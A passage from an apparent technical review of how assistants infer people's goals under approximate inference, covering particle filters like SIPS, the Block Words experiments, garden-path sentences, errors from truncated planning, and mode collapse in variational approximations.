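*Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex* tests what happens when the true model is missing, by removing the model of neural wiring that had generated the data. The posterior concentrated on one or two of the remaining models, generally those most similar to the missing one, and almost all the models it ruled out were very different from the truth. That is mildly reassuring for an assistant, since if it wrongly infers that a person wants tea, the mug it fetches can still be used for coffee. But the similarity is in the predicted behaviour, and goals that share their first few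 actions can call for very different help, as when one person packs a suitcase for a holiday and another packs one to move out.

### Guessing words from blocks

When nobody can write a complete list of possible goals, the assistant has to generate candidates as it goes. In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built a system for this, Open-Ended SIPS, which extends their 2020 particle filter, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). They tested the new system on Block Words, the word-guessing game.

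After each action, the system proposes N new words. It first tries to complete the tower the player just added to, using letter patterns learned from word frequencies. If someone puts I on top of NK, for example, "pink" is an obvious proposal. If the tower doesn't look like part of a word, the system considers whether the player moved a block to reach one underneath. Otherwise, it completes a tower picked at random.

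The system then checks each new word by inverse planning, starting from the beginning of the game. The weight of a newly proposed word is

w = P(g, plans, actions) / Q(g)

where the numerator combines the word's prior with how well the simulated plans explain everything seen so far, and Q(g) is the probability that the proposal would suggest the word. Dividing by Q(g) stops a word from gaining weight merely because it comes to mind easily. Words from earlier steps have their weights multiplied by the probability of the latest action. If the player now puts T on top of P, "pink" loses most of its weight, because that move would be a poor way to spell it. Finally, the system resamples the old and new words down to N particles and merges duplicates by adding their weights.

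Proposing new words at every step is a form of rejuvenation, so the system can recover a goal it had lost. It tests each newly proposed goal against all the earlier actions, so the goal doesn't get more weight than those actions support.

The correction for Q(g) still can't give any probability to a word that no particle holds. Suppose the blocks show UMP and the exact posterior is 0.5 for "chump", 0.3 for "jump" and 0.2 for "hump", while the proposal suggests them with probabilities of 0.05, 0.6 and 0.35. With two draws, "chump" is absent 90% of the time and gets a probability of zero. In the other 10%, it gets a probability of about 0.95 or more, because the correction compensates for how rarely it is proposed by giving it about twenty times the weight of any other word drawn. Its weight is correct on average before normalising, but its average probability afterwards is 0.09 instead of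 0.5. In 36% of runs both draws are "jump", and the system assigns a probability of 1 to a word whose exact probability is 0.3. Fifty draws would reduce the chance of missing "chump" to about 8%.

"Chump" was the goal in one round of the experiment, with "jump" and "hump" as plausible alternatives. Exact inference gave it a substantial probability by the tenth action, although it is a rare word with a low prior. Most people, and the system with two particles, missed it until the twelfth and last action. Evidence can overcome a low prior as soon as it arrives, but it cannot raise the probability of a rarely proposed word until that word is proposed.

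Several towers might suggest the same word, so the true Q(g) is an average over all of them. The system can't easily compute that average, so it uses the probability given the one tower it happened to pick. The resulting weights are still right on average, but this adds further noise, which matters most when there are few weights.

### What the Block Words experiment found

The experiment had 16 rounds of four kinds. In the first kind, completing the visible tower was a good strategy. The second required inverse planning to rule out words like "pink". The third, the garden paths, opened with actions that suggested the wrong word, and the fourth used long or uncommon words. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recruited 100 people, who each watched eight rounds and, at several points, typed in as many guesses as they liked. The researchers treated n guesses as a belief that gave each guess a probability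 of 1/n. They excluded the 175 of 800 responses in which people never updated their guesses or never removed any.

The researchers compared people against three methods: Open-Ended SIPS with 2 to 50 particles, exact inference over all 145 to 807 possible words, and the proposals without inverse planning. They defined accuracy as the average probability given to the true word.

| Method | Accuracy |
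|---|---|
| People | 0.139 |
| Exact inference | 0.153 |
| Open-Ended SIPS, 2 particles | 0.153 |
| Open-Ended SIPS, 10 particles | 0.183 |
| Open-Ended SIPS, 50 particles | 0.176 |
| Proposals alone | 0.132 to 0.141 |

Inverse planning clearly helped. In the rounds designed to need it, Open-Ended SIPS scored between 0.169 and 0.234, while the proposals alone scored between 0.134 and 0.159. For example, after a player spelling "stake" put M on top of F, the proposals alone were the only method that did not rate "make" as less likely than "take".

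More particles made much less difference, at least with a good proposal. A test of other proposals shows where they do matter:

| Proposal | 2 particles | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a random tower | 0.115 | 0.162 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.160 |
| Look for a block the player is digging out | 0.118 | 0.157 | 0.160 | 0.170 | 0.165 |
| Complete the latest tower | 0.163 | 0.171 | 0.184 | 0.174 | 0.176 |
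| Latest tower first, then dug-out blocks | 0.153 | 0.163 | 0.183 | 0.177 | 0.176 |

The two weaker proposals did badly with two particles but recovered most of the loss with five. This is direct evidence from goal inference that a poor proposal harms results from a small sample even after the correction.

Why did accuracy then stop rising? Part of the answer is that adding particles moves the system towards exact inference, which scored only 0.153 itself. (Scoring above the exact answer is a sign that even 50 particles had not converged on it. The proposals favour words that complete visible towers, and in these 16 rounds that bias seems to have favoured the true word.)

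The rest of the answer is that the measure used for Block Words averages over runs, which hides swings between them. The kitchen filter that drifted until it put all its probability on one drink was right about 45% of the time, so it gave the true drink an average probability of about 0.45. The exact posterior gives the true drink the same average, so this measure would not distinguish the two.

In a separate comparison of speed, Open-Ended SIPS had an average accuracy of 0.177 with two particles and 0.178 with fifty, but the standard deviation between runs fell from 0.218 to 0.049. With two particles the standard deviation was larger than the average, so many runs must have given the true word almost no probability while a few gave it a lot. What appear to be the same settings scored 0.153 with two particles in the main comparison, so small differences in the averages are partly noise. A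 user gets only one run, so going from two particles to fifty matters far more to them than the averages suggest.

### Garden paths, in words and in sentences

In one garden-path round the true word was "mother", but the early moves made "tom", "atom" and "custom" look likely. By the eighth action the player had moved on to other letters, but people still favoured "atom" and "custom", and so did Open-Ended SIPS with two particles. The proposals alone, which keep no earlier guesses, had already switched to words like "her" and "other".

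Some of this persistence was a reasonable reading of the evidence under the model, rather than an effect of using only two particles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also plotted the exact posterior, and its three most probable words at that point were "tom", "atom" and "custom". Exact inference did no better in the garden-path rounds overall, scoring 0.109 against 0.139 for two particles and 0.112 for people. With the approximation, however, an abandoned alternative can return only if the system proposes it again. The researchers report that larger samples mostly avoided getting stuck because they contained more new guesses at each step.

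The term "garden path" comes from research on reading. *Modeling the effects of memory on human online sentence processing* (Levy, Reali and Griffiths, 2008) uses a particle filter to explain why people stumble over "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped." Most readers take "brought" as the main verb, but the sentence means that someone brought the woman a sandwich and she tripped. Each particle in the model is a partial grammatical analysis, and the filter resamples after every word.

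With 1,000 particles, the filter assigned the correct reading a probability of about 5% just before "tripped" and 63% just after it. With 20 particles, 83% of filters still had a workable analysis at "kitchen", but only 17% had one after "tripped". A single draw of 20 particles would miss a reading with 5% probability only 36% of the time, so most of the loss presumably came from repeated resampling and from each particle also needing to have the details right.

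Levy and colleagues used this to explain "digging in", where people find it harder to recover from a misreading the longer the ambiguous stretch lasts. For example, "Tom heard the gossip about the neighbors wasn't true" is harder to read than the same sentence without "about the neighbors". The filter may delete the less likely reading at each extra word, even if the word carries no evidence about which reading is right. When 32 people rated sentences for difficulty, the size of the effect differed between types of ambiguity, as the model predicted.

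Maina-Kilaas and Levy (2026), in *Algorithmic Consequences of Particle Filters for Sentence Processing*, proved that the effect doesn't depend on losing the reading altogether. They assume that the extra words carry no information, so that resampling is the only thing that happens. The average probability the filter gives to the next word then stays the same, but its average surprisal, the negative logarithm of that probability, rises with every resampling step for any word that the readings predict differently. The increase per step is roughly

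(1 / 2N) × E[CV²]

where N is the number of particles and CV is the standard deviation of the word's probability across the surviving readings, divided by its mean. It is largest when the word fits only an unpopular reading. In their main example, the wrong reading has a probability of 0.8 and gives the next word 0.004, while the right reading gives it 0.5. The surprisal is 2.3 under exact inference and approaches 4.6 as resampling continues. If the right reading is the popular one, it goes from 0.9 to only 1.7.

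The same mathematics applies to goals. Averaging probabilities hides the damage, as in Block Words, while a logarithmic score reveals it by heavily penalising near-zero belief in the true goal. It is less settled whether people become more committed to a misreading as they read on. Maina-Kilaas and Levy note that if experiments failed to find robust real-time effects, this would be evidence against models that resample regularly.

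When none of the parser's analyses can accommodate "tripped", the failure is obvious. A goal filter built on the Boltzmann-rational model gives no such warning, because the model assigns every action some probability under every goal.

### Resembling people is not the same as helping them

The two-particle version of Open-Ended SIPS matched people best. The similarity score divides the probability two distributions share by the total area they cover together, so 1 means identical and 0 means no overlap. Two particles scored 0.354, larger samples between 0.336 and 0.342, and exact inference 0.309. Comparing one half of the participants with the other half gave 0.439. The two-particle version also came closest to how much people differed from one another.

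This supports the idea that people consider only a few goals at a time, but the margins are modest. The researchers also chose the proposal and its settings to resemble the human answers, while exact inference had no settings to adjust. Some of the apparent human overconfidence could also be a sensible response to the payment scheme. A correct guess earned ten cents divided by the number of guesses, so participants could earn the most by entering only the most likely word, however unsure they were.

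Even a perfect match with people's judgments would be a weak reason to build an assistant this way. People gave the true word a lower average probability than exact inference did, and an assistant that copies them copies their missed words and fixations along with their speed. Considering only two goals may be reasonable for an onlooker who finds extra thought effortful and loses ten cents by being wrong, but an assistant can do more computation, and its mistakes affect the user. Using 20 particles took 0.44 seconds per action on a laptop, compared with 0.08 for two and 7.3 for exact inference, and cut the spread between runs to 0.069. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to 20 particles when they discuss practical use.

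Later systems draw their candidate goals from broader sources. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) describe a cooking robot that uses a language model to add and drop candidate dishes as the person acts and talks. It made significantly fewer mistakes than the methods they compared it with. The robot also asks a question when the entropy of its beliefs, a measure of how spread out they are, exceeds the penalty for interrupting multiplied by the logarithm of the number of plausible goals.

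That rule can only respond to uncertainty among the goals on the list. After the kettle, with tea, coffee and soup all listed, the entropy is 0.84 of its maximum. With coffee missing, it is 0.65. If the threshold for interrupting were 0.75, the robot would ask the person what they wanted when coffee was listed, and start making tea when it wasn't.

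## Planning that is cut short inside the inference

An assistant can have every possible goal on its list and still get the probabilities wrong, because each likelihood depends on a simulated plan. If the simulation misses the best route to a goal, sensible steps towards that goal look like mistakes. Cutting the search short is tempting because planning takes the most computation. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the original method for inferring what someone values solves a whole planning problem for each hypothesis, perhaps thousands of times. They avoid this by guessing the values of actions first and working back to the rewards, which takes much less computation. This works when the unknown is a reward for every situation, but an assistant with a fixed list of goals still has to plan.

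### A person who plans little and an assistant that searches little

In Doors, Keys & Gems, the maze game from the 2020 experiments by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, each key opens only one door. In one trial, the agent wanted the blue gem, spent its only key on the first door in the way, and got stuck. With more foresight, it would have collected other keys first. In a similar trial, one baseline method switched its inferred goal to the yellow gem at the moment of failure, because it assumed that the agent's goal must still be reachable and yellow was the only gem the agent could still get.

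Short planning of this kind is a fact about the person, and a good model includes it. But if the person knows that a door needs a key and the assistant's own search stops before finding that out, the result is an approximation error.

In practice, one setting often controls both how far the modeled person looks ahead and how much computation the inference uses. The planning budget in the 2024 Block Words model is an example. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tried budgets from 5 to 500, with exact inference over the goals, and found that higher budgets matched human guesses better. They chose 100 because it gave the best fit within a reasonable running time, so the number partly describes people and partly reflects limits on computation. This is one of the few measurements of how the search budget affects goal inference, but it measures similarity to human guesses, not calibration.

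Cusumano-Towner, Radul and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents*, show the same overlap by simulating a traveller with a randomised path planner and plotting 60 runs at each setting. With one attempt and no refinement, the paths scatter over several routes. With one attempt and 1,000 refinement steps, they settle on routes that small changes can't improve, and with ten attempts they concentrate on the best route overall. Cutting the number of attempts to save time therefore also changes the simulated traveller's behaviour, so that it often takes a longer route.

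### How a planning error reaches the odds

Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the log-likelihood of an action is

log P(a | s, g) = −βQ_g(s,a) − log Σ_a′ exp(−βQ_g(s,a′))

Suppose the assistant's estimate of each cost is off by ε_g(s,a). The error enters twice, through the action the person took and through the normalising sum over all the actions they could have taken. Subtracting the exact log-likelihood from the estimated one gives

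δ_g(s,a) = −βε_g(s,a) − log Σ_a′ P(a′ | s, g) exp(−βε_g(s,a′))

For small errors, this is roughly −β times the difference between the error for the chosen action and the probability-weighted average error over all actions. An estimate that makes every route to a goal five steps too long therefore does no harm, because the two terms cancel. Harm arises when the errors differ between actions, for example because the search reaches the end of one route but not another. If no cost is off by more than e, then δ lies between −2βe and 2βe. A larger β magnifies the error, so bad planning distorts the inference more when the assistant assumes the person is careful.

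After T actions, the error in the log-odds between goals g and h is

Σ_t [δ_g(s_t,a_t) − δ_h(s_t,a_t)]

Independent errors that are as often positive as negative partly cancel, and their sum typically grows with the square root of T. Errors that always have the same sign add up with each action, so their sum grows in proportion to T.

### Ten steps towards a key

Suppose a person wants either a gem behind a locked door to the east or a book to the west, and the two are equally likely. The key to the door lies beside the book. Each step in the wrong direction makes the trip two steps longer, one out and one back. With β = 0.25, the person takes the better step with probability 0.62 and the worse one with 0.38. Both goals require going west first, so exact inference stays at 50:50 while the person walks west.

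Suppose the assistant's search is too short to discover that the door needs a key. It computes that someone who wants the gem would head east, so it gives each westward step a probability of 0.38 under the gem and 0.62 under the book. Each step counts about 0.5 nats against the gem, where a nat is a unit of natural-log odds. Ten steps count 5 nats, so the odds against the gem are e^5, or about 148 to 1. The assistant is 99.3% sure of the book when it should have no preference. With β = 1, each step would count 2 nats, and three steps would give odds of about 400 to 1.

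The person then picks up the key and turns back. From here the assistant's plans are right, and each step east adds 0.5 nats of evidence for the gem. Ignoring the evidence from picking up the key, ten steps east only bring the assistant back to even odds, while exact inference gives odds of 148 to 1 for the gem. The old error stays in the total unless the assistant plans again and rescores the earlier steps.

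Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give an example in which changing only the map changes the inferred goal. A simulated drone flies past an enclosure with an opening at the bottom. Its goal is probably outside, since it didn't take the direct way in. When they block the opening and keep the flight path the same, a goal inside becomes fairly probable, because the path no longer looks like a detour. If the search missed the blockage, the result would still be that the goal is probably outside.

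Some shortcuts make a planning error permanent. Vered and Kaminka (2017), in *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains*, save time by reusing old plans and dropping unlikely goals. Their pruning rule drops a goal if the latest movement turns too far from the plan previously computed for it (120 degrees in their tests). Someone fetching the key moves 180 degrees away from the assistant's mistaken route to the gem, so the rule would delete the gem at once. Vered and Kaminka call pruning risky because, if the method drops the right goal, it can't return that goal even after seeing every observation. Without pruning, a goal that would make the person's route twice as long as necessary loses only half its score, because each goal's probability is proportional to the length of the ideal route divided by the length of the route that includes the observed path.

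The planner in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (2024) treats a goal as unachievable if it finds no new situations for a fixed number of iterations. This lets it handle goals that are impossible, but if the limit is too low, it could rule out a goal that the person knows how to reach.

### Too few simulated plans

The error in the key example always went in the same direction. Random errors arise when the assistant can't sum over every plan the person might have made, and instead simulates some plans for each goal and counts how many match what the person did. Suppose the observed behaviour has a probability of 0.02 under each of two goals, and the assistant simulates 50 plans for each. On average one plan per goal will match, but each goal has a 36% chance of having no match. In 46% of runs exactly one goal has no match, and the assistant rules it out completely even though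 the evidence favours neither.

Estimates that allow partial matches produce a milder version of the same problem. If each goal's log-likelihood has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the log-odds have an error with standard deviation σ√2. For σ = 2, that is 2.83. The assistant gives one of two equally likely goals a probability above 90% whenever the log-odds are more than log 9, or 2.20, from zero. The chance of that is

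2 × [1 − Φ(2.20 / 2.83)] ≈ 0.44

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In about 10% of runs one goal even gets more than 99%. Bringing the 44% down to 1% requires reducing σ to about 0.6, which takes roughly eleven times as many simulations if the error shrinks with the square root of their number.

A standard deviation of 2 is easy to reach. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2020) explains that a fixed number of simulations cannot give log-likelihoods that are right on average. Inverse binomial sampling instead keeps simulating until a simulated action matches the real one. If that happens on the nth attempt, the estimate is −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)), or zero if n = 1. On average this estimate exactly equals the log-likelihood, but its variance is 0.58 for an action with probability 0.5. Seven such actions, estimated once each, give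 a total variance of about 4, which is a standard deviation of about 2. The method also estimates its own variance reliably, so an assistant could tell when its odds were mostly noise.

Random error can also acquire a direction. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues use a trained neural network to guess which internal random choices would have led the planner to a given path, and then correct for the guess by weighting:

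P̂(z | g) = (1/K) Σ_k p(u_k, z | g) / q(u_k | z, g)

Here z is the path, u_k is the kth guess at the planner's choices, p is the planner's own distribution and q is the network's. The estimate is unbiased, but its logarithm is too low on average. With one guess, the average shortfall is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the network's distribution to the correct distribution. If that divergence is 0.5 nats for one goal and 3 for another, the second goal loses an average of 2.5 nats relative to the first, a factor of about 12, only because the network is worse at imitating plans for it.

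Their algorithm uses noisy likelihoods without this penalty. It repeatedly proposes a change of goal and accepts or rejects it by comparing estimated likelihoods, keeping the current estimate until it accepts a new one. By a standard result, this converges on the exact posterior because the likelihood estimates are right on average. Convergence may take a long time, since the algorithm is slow to abandon a goal whose likelihood it has overestimated by chance, and an assistant that stops early may report that goal with unjustified confidence.

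### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

SIPS, the 2020 particle filter, builds limited planning into its model of the person. The simulated person first draws a random search budget, averaging 38 in the main experiments, which caps how many situations they examine before acting. They then run a randomised version of A*, a standard search algorithm that scores each situation by the cost of getting there plus the estimated cost of the rest. Situations with a lower score f are more likely to be examined next, with probability proportional to exp(−f/γ), where γ sets the amount of randomness.

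When the budget runs out, the person adopts a partial plan that leads to the last situation chosen, such as standing next to a key. They follow it until it ends or something unexpected happens, then plan again. Most steps need no new planning, which keeps the method fast.

Each particle holds a goal and a partial plan. When a new observation arrives, SIPS extends only the plans that have run out or no longer apply. It then multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the observation given that particle's simulated situation. If the effective sample size is below a quarter of the number of particles, SIPS resamples.

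Simulated people follow their plans exactly, so only the observation noise allows for differences between a simulated person and the real one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set this noise to a standard deviation of 0.25 for numbers such as a position on the grid. If a particle's simulated person is one square away from the real one, its weight therefore falls by a factor of e^8, or about 3,000, in a single step, relative to a particle in the right place. With ten particles per goal, a goal's probability depends heavily on whether any of its plans happens to follow the person's path.

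They tested SIPS in four domains. In Taxi, a driver carries a passenger across a grid. Doors, Keys & Gems is the maze game. This version of Block Words has only five possible words, and Intrusion Detection has 20 possible combinations of attacks on computer servers. The table gives averages after a quarter and three quarters of the actions.

| Domain | Goals | Probability of true goal, at ¼ | True goal ranked first, at ¼ | Probability of true goal, at ¾ | True goal ranked first, at ¾ |
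|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 0.44 | 53% | 0.62 | 67% |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 0.37 | 74% | 0.61 | 74% |
| Block Words | 5 | 0.47 | 78% | 0.90 | 91% |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 0.56 | 65% | 0.87 | 87% |

The paper reports no calibration curve, so confidence has to be inferred from the reported probabilities. Their averages alone don't show whether SIPS was overconfident, but the spread in one domain suggests it was. When agents in Intrusion Detection planned imperfectly, the true goal's probability at the three-quarter mark had a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.41. That is about the largest standard deviation possible for probabilities with this mean, and it occurs only when every probability is 0 or 1. SIPS must therefore have given the true goal a probability near 1 in about four fifths of these cases and near 0 in the rest. It seems to have ruled out the true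 goal about one time in five, which a calibrated observer would almost never do.

The sampling is the most likely cause. These agents planned with the same search settings that SIPS assumed, so a wrong model of the person is not an obvious explanation. SIPS also ran without its rejuvenation moves in these tests, so it could not recover a goal once all of that goal's particles were gone. The evidence is indirect and comes from a small number of trajectories, but it suggests that approximation error made SIPS overconfident in a real goal-inference task.

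### When the assumed planner is wrong

Reviewers of the SIPS paper worried that the method requires knowing how the person plans, and the meta-reviewer asked Zhi-Xuan and colleagues to acknowledge this as a limitation. The robustness tests partly address the concern, but they measure only how often SIPS ranked the true goal first at the three-quarter mark, not how confident it was when it was wrong.

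Five people each produced 30 trajectories, split between the maze and Block Words. SIPS ranked the true goal first in 79% of the maze trajectories and 73% of the Block Words ones, compared with 73% and 87% for simulated agents that matched its assumptions. When maze agents examined an average of eight situations instead of 38, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 53% of cases, compared with 73% for the same kind of agent when it assumed the right budget. Overestimating how far a person plans can therefore make inferences about their goals less accurate.

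Poor guidance for the search did more damage. In Block Words, SIPS normally uses a fairly informative rule to estimate how far a plan is from reaching the goal. When it used a crude rule that only counts the goal's unmet conditions, while the agents used the better one, its success rate fell from 77% to 33%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. An assistant would have the same problem if its model of a person planned less well than the person does.

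### When short planning makes an assistant too unsure

Truncated planning can also leave the inference uncertain instead of confidently wrong, as it did for the 2020 baseline that did no better than a blind guess in Intrusion Detection. In the maze, the same method, value iteration, gave each of the three gems a probability of 0.33 throughout when run with 250,000 updates, and using a million barely helped in preliminary tests. The updates had not carried information from the gems back to the agent's location, so all its actions looked equally good for every goal and the posterior never changed.

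The direction of the error depends on where the search fails. If the search finds nothing useful for any goal, the assistant stays unsure. If it finds a route to the book but misses the route to the gem, the assistant becomes confident that the user wants the book.

A second version of the baseline was given the situations in the test trajectories in advance, which let its planning succeed. By the halfway mark, it ranked the true goal first in every Intrusion Detection trajectory but gave it an average probability of only 0.24. This underconfidence comes more from the model's settings than from short planning. The baseline discounts a reward of 1 by 10% per step, so stepping away from a goal instead of towards it changes the value by at most 0.19. With the noise parameter set to 1, hardly any single action could be strong evidence.

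Thorough planning doesn't guarantee calibration either. A third baseline computed an optimal plan for every goal at every step, using up to 30 times as much computation as SIPS. It usually ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS did, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that its posterior may not be suitably calibrated. In the maze where the agent doubles back for a key, the baseline was overconfident that the agent wanted the yellow gem and slow to recover. It treats a goal as exponentially less likely the more the agent's route to it exceeds the optimal one, so it heavily penalised the blue gem for the agent's initial detour.

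### Faster planners in goal recognition

That baseline adapts a method from Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*. For each goal G, they ask a planner for the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O and the cheapest plan that doesn't. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, the likelihood is

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

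A fast planner that stops at the first plan it finds may overestimate a cost but never underestimates it. Δ can still be wrong in either direction because it is the difference between two costs. Suppose the true costs are equal and β = 1. The likelihood falls from 0.5 to 0.05 if the planner's plan with the observed actions is three steps too long, and rises to 0.95 if the other plan is.

The formula is itself an approximation, because it considers only the best plan of each kind. Ramírez and Geffner give the example of a goal with four plans of equally low cost, only one of which includes the observed actions. The likelihood should be 0.25, but the formula gives 0.5. They consider the approximation reasonable when low-cost plans are much more likely than high-cost ones and the best plans of the two kinds are unique or differ in cost.

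They compared three planners: an optimal one, one that returned the best plan it could find within a time limit, and a greedy one that stopped at its first plan. In most of their six domains the greedy planner did nearly as well as the optimal one. The exception was their version of Block Words, with 20 possible words:

| Share of actions observed | Optimal: true word among the most likely | Optimal: words tied as most likely | Greedy: true word among the most likely | Greedy: words tied as most likely |
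|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 6 | 0% | 1.67 |
| 30% | 100% | 3.25 | 50% | 2 |
| 50% | 100% | 2.23 | 54% | 1.23 |
| 70% | 100% | 1.27 | 73% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.13 | 73% | 1.07 |

The harm is clearest in the first row. After a tenth of the actions, the optimal planner left an average of six words tied for first place, and the true word was always among them. The greedy planner's mistakes broke the ties, leaving fewer than two words in first place, and the true word was never among them. Ramírez and Geffner report ranks, not probabilities, so a word could have won narrowly. Still, the assistant ranked some words above others without evidence to support it. Even after every action had been observed, the greedy planner missed the true word in 27% of cases.

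The greedy planner took about 53 seconds per problem, the time-limited planner about four minutes, and the optimal planner 20 to 35 minutes. Given at least 30% of the actions, the time-limited planner found the true word as reliably as the optimal one. In this test, planning moderately longer than the greedy planner did removed nearly all the harm from cutting planning short.

However, extra planning can't supply information that the model leaves out. In *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition*, Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues (2023) applied the method to an invented smart-home resident who drinks two beers and then walks to the toilet. The problem was small enough for the planner to handle easily. Yet two steps before the end, the method gave the toilet and the shower a probability of 0.495 each, because drinking beer isn't a step in any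 plan to use a toilet. Wilken and colleagues added a component that learns such links from recorded behaviour, and the method then recognised goals earlier.

### Inferring how far a person plans

Since people differ in how far they plan, an assistant could infer the budget along with the goal. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, describe an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one but heads for the blue one when the route to the orange one is hard to find. The best route to the orange star costs the same as before, so a Boltzmann-rational model can't explain the change. Their model explains it by a limit on the agent's search, and averages over the possible limits b:

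P(a | s, g) = Σ_b P(b) P(a | s, g, b)

This would take a lot of computation if each budget needed its own search. They use algorithms that can stop at any time with a provisional answer, so one long run also supplies the answers for every shorter budget.

In a maze with simulated agents that searched between 1 and 20 steps ahead, the model recovered the budgets almost perfectly. It predicted 44% of the agents' next actions, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann-rational model and 16% for a model that always searched 20 steps. This was a favourable test, because the agents followed the same kind of model. The gains on human data were small. In chess the model predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for a model that varied a different search setting by player strength. In a game where people describe colours to a partner, it did slightly worse than the Boltzmann-rational model when the researchers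 grouped rounds by difficulty. The inferred budgets were plausible, since they rose with chess players' ratings and with the time they had to think. Jacob and colleagues did not test whether the model's beliefs about goals were calibrated.

In the key example, averaging over budgets would limit the damage. Suppose the assistant considers four budgets equally likely, and only a search with the longest one finds that the door needs a key. If the person's budget stays the same throughout, the gem's likelihood is always at least a quarter of the value computed with the longest budget, so after ten steps west the odds against the gem are about 4 to 1 instead of 148 to 1. Jacob and colleagues' model offers less protection because it draws a new budget at every step. Each westward step then has a probability of 0.44 if the gem is the goal, and the odds reach 33 to 1. Both figures require the assistant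 to run the longest search itself. If all its searches stop before they reach the key, averaging still gives 148 to 1.

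## Variational and neural approximations that cover too few goals

Variational inference turns the search for the posterior into a fitting problem. The assistant chooses a family of simple distributions, such as bell curves, and looks for the member q that comes closest to the exact posterior p. It usually measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, putting q first:

KL(q‖p) = Σ_g q(g) log [ q(g) / p(g) ]

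This order is convenient because the average is over q, which is easy to sample, and because the assistant needs p only up to a constant, so it can skip the sum over all goals in Bayes' rule. But it also weights each goal's term by q(g), so a goal that q leaves out adds nothing to the total, however probable it is under p.

### One peak out of two

Suppose an assistant controls the heating, and the exact posterior over the temperature a person wants has two peaks. With probability 0.8 the person is going to bed and wants the room at about 18°C. With probability 0.2 they are about to bath a baby and want it at about 23°C. Each peak is a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a degree, but the assistant has to approximate the posterior with a single bell curve.

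| Fitted curve | KL(q‖p) | KL(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, on 18°C | 0.22 | 9.5 |
| Narrow, on 23°C | 1.61 | 39.5 |
| Wide, over both | 3.5 | 0.92 |

The wide curve has the correct mean and standard deviation, about 19°C and 2°C. But it puts about 60% of its probability more than a degree away from either peak, at temperatures the person almost certainly doesn't want, and KL(q‖p) penalises that heavily. The narrow curve on 18°C has a much lower KL(q‖p), so it is chosen. The assistant is then certain that the person is going to bed, although it should expect to be wrong one time in five. Minimising KL(p‖q) instead would select the wide curve.

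The divergence stays fairly small when q ignores every peak but one. If that peak has mass w and q fits it perfectly, the divergence is −log w. With ten equally likely peaks, that is 2.3 nats, still less than the wide curve's divergence here.

These errors arise when the goal is a continuous quantity or has many parts, and q is too simple to describe the posterior. With a short list of goals like tea, coffee and soup, q can be any set of probabilities, so the best fit is the exact posterior.

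A richer family helps only if the fitting procedure finds the right member. *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (2024) studies mixtures of bell curves that could represent every peak exactly. The fit can still lose peaks if two curves settle on the same peak or one curve's weight shrinks to zero. The paper attributes this to the optimisation, and finds that the distance between peaks matters in the same way for normalizing flows, a much more flexible family built from neural networks.

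### Linked preferences treated as independent

When a goal has several parts, a common shortcut is to give each part its own distribution and ignore the links between them. This is mean-field variational inference. Suppose the assistant wants to know which drink the person is making and whether they take milk, and the exact posterior is:

| | Milk | No milk |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Coffee | 0.02 | 0.18 |

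An independent q is defined by two numbers, the probability of tea and the probability of milk. The exact value of both is 0.8. But setting both to 0.8 would give tea without milk a probability of 0.16, which is eight times too high, and the divergence would be 0.48. The best fit sets both to about 0.97, which lowers the divergence to 0.19. The assistant is then 97% sure of tea when the evidence supports 80%. Because q can't represent the link between milk and tea, it can give the unlikely combinations a low probability only by nearly ruling out coffee.

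Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, prove in general that the best mean-field fit puts almost all its probability on one peak when two peaks differ clearly in at least two parts. For example, if the peaks have masses 0.8 and 0.2, and each has independent parts and at least 99% of its probability on its own side of both dividing lines, their theorem implies that every best fit gives one of the peaks at most about 1.3%.

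Under the theorem, the dropped peak need not be the smaller one. When the peaks don't overlap and are equally easy to fit, the method picks the larger, so if one peak's share rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the assistant switches from certainty about one goal to certainty about the other. If one peak is harder to fit, perhaps because the preferences within it are linked, the method may pick the other. With masses of 0.8 and 0.2, it picks the smaller peak once the larger peak's fitting error exceeds the smaller's by more than log 4, or 1.39 nats. The assistant would then be certain of a goal that has an 80% chance of being wrong.

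In an experiment with two equal peaks, Sheng and colleagues found that the starting point could determine which peak the fit kept. To fix this, they rotate the coordinates while fitting the approximation q, so that the peaks differ in only one coordinate. In the kitchen, this would be like treating "tea with milk" as one option. They leave a general remedy for three or more peaks to future work.

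### Networks that output a posterior

Amortised inference does most of the computation in advance. A designer simulates many people with known goals and trains a neural network to turn behaviour into a distribution over goals. The assistant then needs only one pass through the network for each new user. Training usually maximises the average log-probability that the network gives to the true goal, which is equivalent to minimising KL(p‖q) averaged over behaviours. This direction of the KL divergence heavily penalises giving too little probability to plausible goals, so a flexible enough network with unlimited simulations would learn the exact posterior.

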